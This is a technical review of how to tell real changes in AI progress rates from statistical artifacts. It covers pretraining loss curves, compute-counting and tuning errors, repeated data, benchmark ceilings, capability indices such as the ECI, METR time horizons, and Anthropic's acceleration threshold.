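Both companies plotted loss against time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two line segments to OpenAI's series by release date. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR, which published the analysis, put the speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心. The exact date of the change is less certain. According to a discussion in *i m confused by the change in the metr trend*, someone tested a similar fit to METR's task-length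 data by repeatedly leaving points out. The middle half of the estimated breakpoints covered only about two and a half months, but the 5th percentile was more than a year earlier.

OpenAI's loss clearly fell faster in 2026, but a bend in loss plotted against time may not appear when loss is plotted against compute. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied all the research accumulated in that time to a single model, codenamed Spud. If so, a better training recipe might have lowered the whole curve of loss against compute without changing its slope. gw considers this the null hypothesis to beat. Testing it requires knowing how much compute was used for each model, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) asks for a chart with that information in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

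Outside estimates of training compute are a poor substitute for known figures. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP applies to most of the 2026 Claude models, though Mythos may be an exception. If the ceiling does apply to Mythos, the guess is at least ten times too high. At a slope of 0.15, a tenfold error moves a point five times as far off the line as the late bend does at 10^24 FLOP.

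No one knows the loss floor either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview to 0.225 for its November internal model. If the floor is zero, reducible loss fell by 10%, which at a slope of 0.15 is equivalent to doubling compute. If the floor is 0.200, reducible loss halved, which at the same slope is equivalent to increasing compute a hundredfold.

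There may also be fewer runs than models. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 also have almost identical losses, at about 0.904. Models can share a pretrained base, and an analyst who counts those models separately counts the same chance error several times.

Even the shape of OpenAI's curve is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI has used a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) since GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the change. Longer tokens usually raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz also notes that the held-out set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape could be a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

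### GPT-4.5 as a wall

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025. Many commentators, without knowing its loss, took its modest benchmark gains as a sign that scaling up pretraining had stopped producing large improvements. Figures published 21 months later show that it predicted OpenAI's code better than GPT-4 had, with a loss of 0.876 against about 0.91. An outsider would need the scaling curve to judge whether this improvement was smaller than predicted.

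The prediction-interval formula can't be used when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the only earlier runs. A line passes exactly through two points, so there is no scatter from which to estimate the noise. The outsider has to assume the noise as well as the floor and the compute.

Suppose the floor is 0.70 and compute rose tenfold at each step. Then log10 reducible loss fell by 0.140 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but only by 0.077 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so the slope would appear to have nearly halved. But a forecast one step beyond two equally spaced runs has a standard error of √6·σ, because it combines twice the second run's error with the errors of the first run and the new one. With σ = 0.07, that is 0.17, while the shortfall is only 0.063. Even with σ = 0.03, the shortfall is less than one standard error. If GPT-4.5 used 3.5 times GPT-4's compute instead of ten times, there would be no shortfall. The three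 losses are therefore compatible with either a near-halving of the slope or no change.

Part of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from comparing it with o1 and had little to do with pretraining. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, ten points above GPT-4o. The earlier o1 scored 142.5 despite its higher loss, because reinforcement learning had improved its reasoning. That made a larger pretrained model look like a poor use of compute.

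OpenAI's loss has since fallen to 0.732, so the strongest version of the claim, that pretraining stopped improving at GPT-4.5's level, is wrong unless the measurements are badly misleading. Raschka reads the series as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. But OpenAI reached those lower losses with later recipes and an undisclosed amount of compute, so they do not show whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the curve for its own recipe. OpenAI could check that against smaller runs with the same recipe, if it trained any.

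## Ruling out bends made by the training recipe or the benchmark

Even when a test correctly rejects a straight line, the bend may come from how the developer trained or scored the models. A few extra small training runs, or rescoring existing models, will reveal most of these causes. The best-documented example comes from the two most influential papers on scaling laws, which gave developers conflicting advice.

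Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both about 3.2 times. If C is compute, the best model size grows as C^0.73 under the first rule and as C^0.50 under the second.

### Recount the compute and retune the small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this and other explanations with more than 900 training runs on two datasets. It began with a close copy of the 2020 set-up and corrected one difference at a time. The table shows the exponent for model size after each step.

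| Set-up | RefinedWeb data | OpenWebText2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune each model size (constant learning rate) | 0.497 | 0.518 |

(The first row corresponds to 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found before they adjusted for batch size.)

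Correcting the compute count made the largest difference. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the last layer, which turns a model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and so understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. They also raised the learning rate to its peak over a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, at every model size. For the smallest models, this warm-up was at least as long as the best length for the whole training run. The learning-rate schedule, the first suspected cause, changed the exponent by only about 0.03.

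Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate the exponent that would appear in a study of small models that ignored the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This apparent exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the fitted constants. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings. Using small models and ignoring embeddings accounts for the published 0.73, but the overlong warm-up is also needed to explain the unadjusted 0.88.

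This is consistent with the 2026 finding by Lourie and colleagues that the way parameters are counted matters little, because they judged how well each law described loss, not how to split compute between model and data.

These mistakes also distort the loss curve, in opposite directions. Pearce and Song estimate total parameters from non-embedding parameters N as

total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

Counting embeddings roughly doubles the parameter count of a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters, but adds only 5% to that of a model with a billion. If the true slope is 0.15, leaving embeddings out of the compute estimate makes the smaller model's log10 reducible loss look 0.046 too low for its compute, and the larger one's only 0.003 too low. The curve starts out too shallow and then seems to steepen, so progress appears to accelerate.

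An overlong warm-up does the reverse. In the runs by Porian and colleagues, shortening the warm-up and tuning each model size both cut loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest scales but made little difference at the largest. Any tuning error that fades with scale in this way produces a false bend. A curve can also look right because two errors cancel. In these runs, undercounted compute happened to offset the false bend almost perfectly, so the uncorrected loss curve nearly coincided with the fully corrected one.

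Recounting compute requires no training. To check the warm-up and batch size, the developer can retrain the two or three smallest models with a shorter warm-up and smaller batches. If their losses drop by more than the normal variation between random seeds, the early part of the curve was too steep.

A change of architecture can also cause a kink. Kaplan and colleagues' loss curve has a conspicuous lump near 9 × 10^14 FLOP, where the networks change from one layer to two. They left the one-layer networks out of their fits. As with a change of code or data, repeating a run or two near the switch with both designs would reveal the kink.

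### Try another split at the same compute

A developer who divides compute badly between model size and data can produce a smooth bend, even without noise. Suppose the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit is exactly right, and a developer starts with the best split at 10^20 FLOP but then follows the 2020 rule. At 10^24 FLOP, the developer would train a model with 710 billion parameters on 235 billion tokens, while the best split would be about 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. The loss would be 0.038 nats higher than with the best split, and the slope would have fallen from 0.178 to 0.130, even though the formula relating loss to model size and data stayed the same.

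Developers have made this kind of mistake. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the refitted formula, the two models' losses differ by about 0.026 nats, nearly twice the gap that the late bend leaves at 10^24 FLOP.

Developers also train models on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, often deliberately, because small models are cheaper to run. In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. They found that loss fell more slowly with compute as this ratio rose to about 50. Between 50 and 1,700, the exponent stayed near 0.052. (They fitted these exponents without a loss floor, so the values are not comparable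 with slopes of reducible loss.) If the ratio drifts upwards along a ladder of training runs, the curve can therefore appear to bend.

To check whether the split of compute between model size and training data caused the bend, the developer can train one or two models of different sizes with the same compute as the suspect run. If that is too expensive, the developer can run the same test at a tenth of the compute. If a different size gives a lower loss at the same compute, the split caused at least part of the bend.

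The same check would help explain the curvature that Hoffmann and colleagues reported at the upper end of their own runs. The best model size also curved, which made them suspect that very large budgets might call for even smaller models than they recommended. Porian and colleagues saw curvature in loss too, but a power law with a floor fitted the loss in their tuned runs and extrapolated well. One further model, trained with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, fell on the predicted trend. So at least part of the curvature probably comes from the loss approaching its floor.

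However, a floor can't explain curvature in the best model size, because under the additive formula that size follows a power law in compute whatever the floor is. Hoffmann and colleagues cited this curvature to explain why their formula gave smaller models than their other two methods, with an exponent of 0.46 instead of about 0.50. But the corrected fit gives 0.51, so the fitting error may explain that discrepancy. It remains unclear whether the best model size really curves at high compute.

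### Check for repeated and redundant data

Repeated data can cause a real bend. If a developer runs out of new text and trains on the same text again, loss falls more slowly, and the next run will not return to the old line. But the cause is a shortage of data, so fresh data could restore the slope.

In the law that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023, each repetition is worth less than the one before, so the benefit levels off. Later experiments found something worse: *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss starts to rise after too many repetitions. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes through the same text and added a penalty to the additive formula:

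L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and P is a fitted constant. Repeated text still helps through the third term, but the last term adds a penalty for overfitting, which is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. In a more flexible version with four fitted constants, each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

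They tested the new law against the standard additive formula, which treats repeated text as new, by training the model each predicted would be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The additive formula's model had 700 million parameters, trained for 10 passes, and reached a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 20.44. The new law's model had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for 3 passes, and reached 17.73, which is a loss 0.14 nats lower. That difference is ten times the late bend's gap at 10^24 FLOP, so a developer short of data could see a very large bend just from using the additive formula.

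*Practical Scaling Laws* describes how the same limit appears as models grow. With finite data, loss approaches a higher floor than it would with unlimited data. Beyond a critical model size, the best achievable loss rises, even with unlimited compute. Loss keeps falling under a shallower power law, so an upturn at the end of a well-tuned curve points to overfitting.

A bend caused by repeated data may not show up in small runs. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. The smaller models stayed on the normal trend even when the pool was small, while the larger ones fell further and further behind it. Loss was hard to extrapolate from the small runs, but the percentage gap between each run's loss and that of a matching run on fresh text remained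 predictable.

Kazdan and colleagues suspect that removing exact copies will not fully solve the problem, because more capable models learn nearly the same thing from a document and its translation. They estimate how many independent documents a training set is worth as

effective documents = n/(1 + ρ·(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures how similarly the model treats two versions of one meaning. If each meaning appears ten times, the dataset's effective size is about half its actual size when ρ is 0.1 and about a sixth when ρ is 0.5. Since ρ grows with capability, the same dataset has a smaller effective size for a stronger model. Among 190 million web documents, near-duplicates in meaning also became much more common than a power law predicted once the sample passed about 10 million documents. For a synthetic dataset,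 this happened at about 1 million.

They could not afford to train models large enough to recognise duplicates in meaning, so they used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. Redundant meaning is therefore a plausible cause of bends at the frontier, but nobody has shown that it causes one. Chen and colleagues found some indirect support in a study of more than 400 models, where performance levelled off sooner on datasets with many similar documents.

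Chen and colleagues also argue that a poor learning rate or batch size can't cause a slowdown, because these hurt performance from the start. That holds only if the harm stays the same as models grow. The harm shrank with scale in Porian and colleagues' runs, and Kim and colleagues found that a setting that suited the smallest model made larger ones level off early. A developer should therefore check the tuning before attributing a slowdown to the data.

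The cleanest check is to repeat the suspect run with fresh text, but a developer with enough fresh text would already have used it. The developer can instead recreate the shortage in a small run. If the suspect run trained a 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion unique tokens for four passes, the developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion unique tokens for four passes, and another of the same size on 40 billion unique tokens for one pass. In the simplest version of Lovelace and colleagues' law, the penalty for repetition depends only on R and N/U, so it should be the same number of nats in the large run and the small repeated run. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty by about 70%, so testing stronger weight decay offers another clue. Neither check would reliably reveal redundancy that only the larger model can recognise.

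### Remove the benchmark's ceiling and floor

Benchmark scores flatten as they approach 100%, because no model can score higher. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in compute, and its chance of answering a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−ability)). As ability goes from 0 to 4, the score rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The first tenfold increase adds 23 points and the fourth adds 3, although ability rises by the same amount each time.

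The logit scale removes this flattening. If p is the share of correct answers, its logit is ln(p/(1 − p)), which in this example recovers the model's ability exactly. But the logit does this only if a perfect model would score 100% and a useless one zero. The table shows what happens if the answer key is wrong for 3% of questions, so no model gets credit for them, or if models guess among four choices when they don't know the answer.

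| Ability | Score on a perfect test | Logit with 3% of answers miskeyed | Logit with four-way guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | −2.03 | −0.67 |
| −1 | 26.9% | −1.04 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 50.0% | −0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.77 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 3.00 | 4.29 |

With the faulty key, the slope falls from 0.99 per decade at the bottom to 0.50 at the top, so six bad questions out of 200 are enough to make progress seem to halve. Guessing has the opposite effect, with a slope of about 0.5 at the bottom that roughly doubles by the top. The remedy is to rescale the score before taking the logit:

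p = (score − g)/(c − g)

where g is the score from guessing and c is the highest score anyone could get. As with the floor of a loss curve, an error in c does the most damage close to the limit. The analyst can estimate c by rereading the questions that the strongest models get wrong. On a 200-question test with a score of 95%, there are only ten.

Even with a perfect answer key, a short test is noisy. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 200 questions is 3.5 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1.5 points at 95%. In the example, the last decade raised the score by 2.9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a full decade of steady progress might not be detectable. Scoring both models on the same questions usually reduces this error somewhat, because they tend to miss the same ones.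 The logit scale does not reduce the noise, since the standard error there is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 95%. The analyst therefore needs harder questions, or many more of them.

### Re-score sudden jumps and repeat them with new seeds

Some benchmark scores stay near chance over a wide range of scale and then rise abruptly. Researchers call the abilities behind such jumps emergent, and disagree about whether the jumps come from the models or the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% lifts the score from 0.1% to only 3%, while raising it another 20 points, to 90%, lifts the score to 35%.

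Critics reply that this does not explain every case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) summarises the dispute and concludes that changing the metric removes some jumps but not others. The analyst can check which kind a jump is by re-scoring the existing models on the probability they gave to the correct answer. If that probability rises smoothly through the jump, the scoring rule created the jump. If the probability jumps too, the change is probably in the models.

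A jump in the models' ability may still depend on the random seed used in training. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that near a jump, the scores of models trained with different seeds can form two groups, one from models that have learned the task and one from models that have not. The share of successful runs rises gradually with scale, but a developer who trains one model per size may see an abrupt change.

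Suppose failed runs score 25%, successful ones score 85%, and half the seeds succeed at a certain size. The average score is then 55%, which is far from what any run scores. The standard deviation between seeds is 30 points, much larger than the binomial error on a 200-question test, which is at most about 3.5 points. If the developer trains five models at that size, there is only about a 6% chance that all succeed or all fail, which would hide the split. The developer should then make two plots against compute, one of the share of runs that succeed and one of the average score of the successful runs.

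### Change the test before trusting its trend

Many benchmarks have no dependable trend that could bend. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, plotting performance against loss on held-out text. They judged that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Of the rest, nine showed no trend, seven were noisy, six rose and fell, four got worse as loss improved, and two jumped.

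The exact figure of 39% means little because it depends heavily on who classifies the plots. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, objected that Lourie and colleagues gave no numerical rule for what counts as predictable. Robertson had OpenAI's o3 model classify the same 46 plots under several sets of instructions, and it called between 3 and 30 of them predictable. But even the most generous classification left out 16 tasks, about a third, including every one that Lourie and colleagues had described as trendless or getting worse.

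The same task can also show different trends in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that had ten tasks in common. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores followed a clean trend in one study and went up and down in the other, which offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was clearer in the other, which covered a wider range.

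Whether a bend appears can also depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on RedPajama and C4, two collections of web text, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code. A developer who changed the training data partway up a ladder could therefore see a bend with one held-out text and not with another.

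To check whether the bend persists, the developer can re-score every model on a second held-out text, and with a different prompt format or number of answer choices. Plotting the benchmark score against loss instead of compute also helps locate the problem. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they are trained on the same data. If loss follows its expected curve against compute but the benchmark score bends, the developer should examine the benchmark before training a larger model.

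## Slope changes in capability scores over time

Most public claims that AI progress has changed speed come from capability scores plotted against release date. The reported changes are speedups, but the statistical test is the same as for a loss curve. Two slopes must fit better than one, and the improvement must be larger than noise and the search for a changepoint would produce. However, spending more on compute makes a line plotted against time steeper, whereas it moves a developer further along a curve plotted against compute.

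Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a rough way to separate spending from methods. They rate each model's capability C on a single scale and relate it to training compute F:

C = k·ln F + b

The capability score C can be written as k ln F + b, where F is compute, k is the gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), and b rises as training methods improve. The yearly rise in C is k times the yearly rise in ln F, plus the yearly rise in b. The central estimates are 0.168 for k and 0.297 a year for the rise in b. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the extra compute adds 0.25 a year and better methods add 0.30. The total is 0.55 a year, the same as the rate measured directly.

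Developers would have to increase compute about 120-fold a year to double that total through spending alone. To double it through methods alone, they would have to make b rise nearly three times as fast. Either change would produce the same bend in capability over time, but only better methods would lift new models above the old curve of capability against compute. The split between compute and methods is very uncertain, because estimates of how fast methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from no reduction to 50-fold a year.

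A change in how analysts measure capability can also bend the line, so it matters how they build the score.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark covers many years of progress, because strong models soon score close to 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which is one number per model. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

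score = σ(α·(C − D))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with D = 2.0 and α = 4, GPT-4, which they rate at 1.60, should score about 17%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 93%.

The fit estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if no benchmark was run on both, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version of the capability scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

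The capability scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every steepness α. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on this choice, so it is a sensible way to report a bend.

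A more serious problem is that the scale may be stretched unevenly. If gaining one unit takes less real improvement near the top than near the bottom, steady progress will seem to accelerate. The S-shaped function sets the spacing between units, much as the floor does for reducible loss. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well. The data therefore don't show which shape is right, although the choice would matter most for models that scored near the top or bottom of every benchmark they took.

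The fit does not use release dates, so it does not force a steady trend. Among models that set a record on release, capability rose roughly linearly at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit with 100 random selections of benchmarks, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of them.

They also looked for signs that developers were tuning models to particular benchmarks. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report publicly than on ones they don't, which is about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences this large fairly often (the average p-value was 0.22). A constant advantage would raise the line without bending it, so tuning would produce a false bend only if it had increased over time.

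### A detector with frequent false alarms

Ho and colleagues then tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration. Their detector fits two line segments to the record-setting models, searches for the best breakpoint, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above a threshold, such as 2, counts as a detection.

The detector was tested on artificial data with a known change in growth rate. In a typical simulation, 600 models come out over ten years, and each is evaluated on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability grows steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the detector found the change within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long on average when the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline,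 but the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The detector also reported an acceleration in 38% of artificial histories that had none. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Some of the prompt detections in the accelerating histories were therefore probably triggered by noise rather than by the acceleration. If someone thinks a doubling is 20% likely, a detection should raise their estimate only to about 40%, even if the detector never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

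The high false-positive rate is expected because the detector compares the ratio with a fixed threshold and ignores the ratio's uncertainty. Suppose four record-setting models come out at even intervals over three months, and their scores scatter by 0.1 units around a steady trend of 0.55 a year. A line fitted to those four scores has a slope with a standard error of 0.54 a year, about as large as the slope itself. The fitted slope would be at least double the true one about 15% of the time, and the detector makes a false alarm more likely by picking the best of many breakpoints. A bootstrap that repeats the whole search on simulated histories with no bend, as described earlier for loss curves, would let the analyst set the false-positive rate in advance.

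On the real data, the detector put a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. The detector's threshold is a ratio of 2, so this didn't count as a detection. But the difference between 1.95 and 2 is too small to be meaningful, and other evidence also supports a speed-up around then.

The date is odd, however, because the obvious cause, reasoning models, came about five months later. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and every model that set a record on the index after that was a reasoning model.

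A jump in level could explain the early date. If capability jumps by J and also starts to grow faster, the new line, extended backwards, meets the old one before the jump. The time between the two is J divided by the change in slope. With Ho and colleagues' slopes, a jump of 0.14 units in September 2024 would put the meeting point in April. A two-segment fit whose lines must join cannot represent the jump, so it would tend to put the corner too early.

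Ordinary noise is enough to explain it too. A line fitted to m evenly spread points has a standard error of about 2σ/√m at its end, where σ is the scatter. Combining the errors of the two lines where they meet gives

standard error of the changepoint ≈ 2σ/(|d|·√(n·q·(1 − q)))

where d is the change in slope, n is the number of models and q is the share of them after the break. With twelve models, half of them after the break, and a scatter of 0.1 units, that comes to about four months. The data would then be compatible with a break in April or in September.

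### Eight curves on four metrics

A change that coincides with a new training method may be part of a longer, gradual acceleration rather than a sharp bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves, including a single straight line, a two-segment line and five smooth curves that steepen in different ways. The most extreme of the smooth curves is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The remaining option fits separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models, allowing both a jump in level and a change of slope.

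Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index built from WeirdML V2 (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks), and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a software task takes a person when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. Epoch AI used the logarithm because time horizons have grown roughly exponentially.

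Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured how well the curve predicted later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this until the data ran out. Before comparing the curves, it chose the average error over the following six months as its main measure.

On the ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizon, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best forecasts across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. This supports the idea that Ho and colleagues' detector had merged a jump and a change in slope into a single early bend.

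Nobody searched for a breakpoint date in the reasoning split, which removes one source of false positives, but the result still calls for caution because analysts knew that reasoning models had done well before they proposed the split. Within the same few months, developers put more computing power into running models, used more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning, and we can't tell from the split which of these changes mattered.

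Epoch AI could not single out one growth curve, because several steepening curves predicted well on each metric. It tested the ranking by dropping each observation in turn, or, for daily series, each block covering a tenth of the data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. The technique has no known false-positive rate, and it probably understates how easily new data could change the ranking, because each trial leaves most of the data unchanged.

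A sudden change in slope can be hard to distinguish from smooth acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for 18 months and then by 16 a year for another 18. The best-fitting quadratic, which accelerates smoothly throughout, stays within about 1.1 points of the index, with a typical difference of 0.4. Yet a year after the data end, the quadratic is nearly 7 points above the continued 16-point-a-year trend, equal to about five months of progress at that rate. The choice of curve therefore matters for forecasting, even though both curves show that progress sped up.

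Epoch AI also checked whether the result depended on which models were included. It repeated the analysis with only record-setting models, then with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also converted the records to a daily series by drawing straight lines between them, so that periods with many releases wouldn't have extra influence. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

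WeirdML V2 was the one metric that showed no sign of acceleration, since a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so the earlier slope is poorly measured and the result is weak evidence that progress on those tasks stayed steady. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, and other abilities may not have sped up as much.

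### Dating a break in METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons have received more public attention than any of the indexes. According to Ho and colleagues, METR originally estimated in 2025 that horizons were doubling about every seven months, with the doubling time possibly shortening to four months in 2024. That would be a 1.75-fold increase in the growth rate, close to the 1.95-fold increase in the index. The two results are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models.

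Suppose twelve frontier models are spread evenly over five years, and 18 months before the end, the doubling time falls from seven months to four. Individual models scatter around the trend by half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. By the standard-error formula for a change in slope, allowing for the break should typically cut the squared error by about half. With twelve points, BIC favors the broken line if the cut exceeds 34%, so the break passes comfortably. An F test with two extra parameters gives a p-value of about 0.06, without a proper correction for the search for the break date. The break in this example is real, but BIC overstates the evidence for it.

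The date of the bend would also be uncertain. The changepoint formula gives it a standard error of about six months, so the 95% interval covers around two years. That is too wide to tell whether reasoning models, cleaner training data or something else that changed in 2024 caused the bend.

The repeated refits of METR's data mentioned earlier, each with some points left out, gave a narrower but lopsided range of dates for the break, so a few models can move the date a long way. As with Epoch AI's ranking test, this method probably understates how much the date would vary with new models.

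The time scale can create a bend. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

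If ability improved steadily, time horizons would rise quickly while frontier models were crossing the easy stretch and then slow down. Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about 46 minutes for o1 (late 2024), which suggests that models crossed the easy stretch between those dates. The uneven scale could have contributed to an apparent speed-up during that period. But it would make later progress look slower, so it cannot explain continued fast growth once horizons reached several hours.

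### Anthropic's disputed doubling

The latest dispute is about a single company. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, for both released and internal models. It then divides the slope since some date by the slope before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the ratio at about 1.7 in the system card for a Claude Haiku model. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.)

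The ratio also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists the two conditions for the threshold to apply. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

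A slope ratio from a few models is very uncertain. Suppose it comes from eight models released three months apart, four on each side of the break. The index rises by 15 points a year before the break and 29 a year after it, and scores scatter around each trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each slope then has a standard error of about 3.6 points a year. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.3. If the analyst also has to estimate the scatter from those eight models, the interval widens to roughly 0.9 to 4.1, which includes 1, the ratio for no change in slope.

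Most of that uncertainty comes from the earlier slope, because the same error of 3.6 points a year is about a quarter of the earlier slope of 15 but only an eighth of the recent slope of 29. If the earlier slope were 20 points a year, the ratio would fall to about 1.45 even with recent progress unchanged. When a report claims that progress has doubled, it is therefore worth checking how precisely it estimates the earlier rate.

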